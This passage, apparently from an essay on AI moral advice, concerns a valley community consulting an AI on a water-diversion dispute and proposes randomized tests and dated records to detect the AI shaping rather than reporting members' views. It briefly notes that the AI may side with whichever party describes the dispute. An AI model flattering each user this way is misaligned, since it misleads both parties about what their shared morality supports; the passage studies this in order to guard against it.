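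The observer can test for this by dividing the members at random into three groups before anyone publishes a verdict. One group hears that their commitments forbid the diversion, another hears that they permit it, and the third hears no verdict. If 75% of the first group, 30% of the second and 50% of the third oppose the diversion, the announcements have created much of the agreement. If all three groups give nearly the same answer, the members probably already had a settled disposition. The observer should tell everyone about the experiment afterwards and show them the rival systems.

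The members can also influence the AI. If a farmer and a fisher each describe their dispute to the AI, it may side with whoever is describing it, and each could come away believing that the valley's morality supports them. The observer can guard against this by having the AI judge both accounts, and a neutral one, in separate conversations.

Widespread use of the AI would make these effects larger. Many communities may have commitments that leave Loop open, and on their own they might settle it differently. If they all consult the same AI and it always applies the use principle, they may all come to forbid the diversion. An outsider could easily mistake this for independent agreement.

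Showing people the rival systems along with any verdict should reduce the AI's influence but may not remove it, since people may prefer whichever system comes first. Recording the members' judgments, with dates, before an AI gives its report also helps. If developers later train a new model on judgments that an older one has influenced, agreement between the two models would be poor evidence of what the community accepted. The observer could test the new model against the earlier record.
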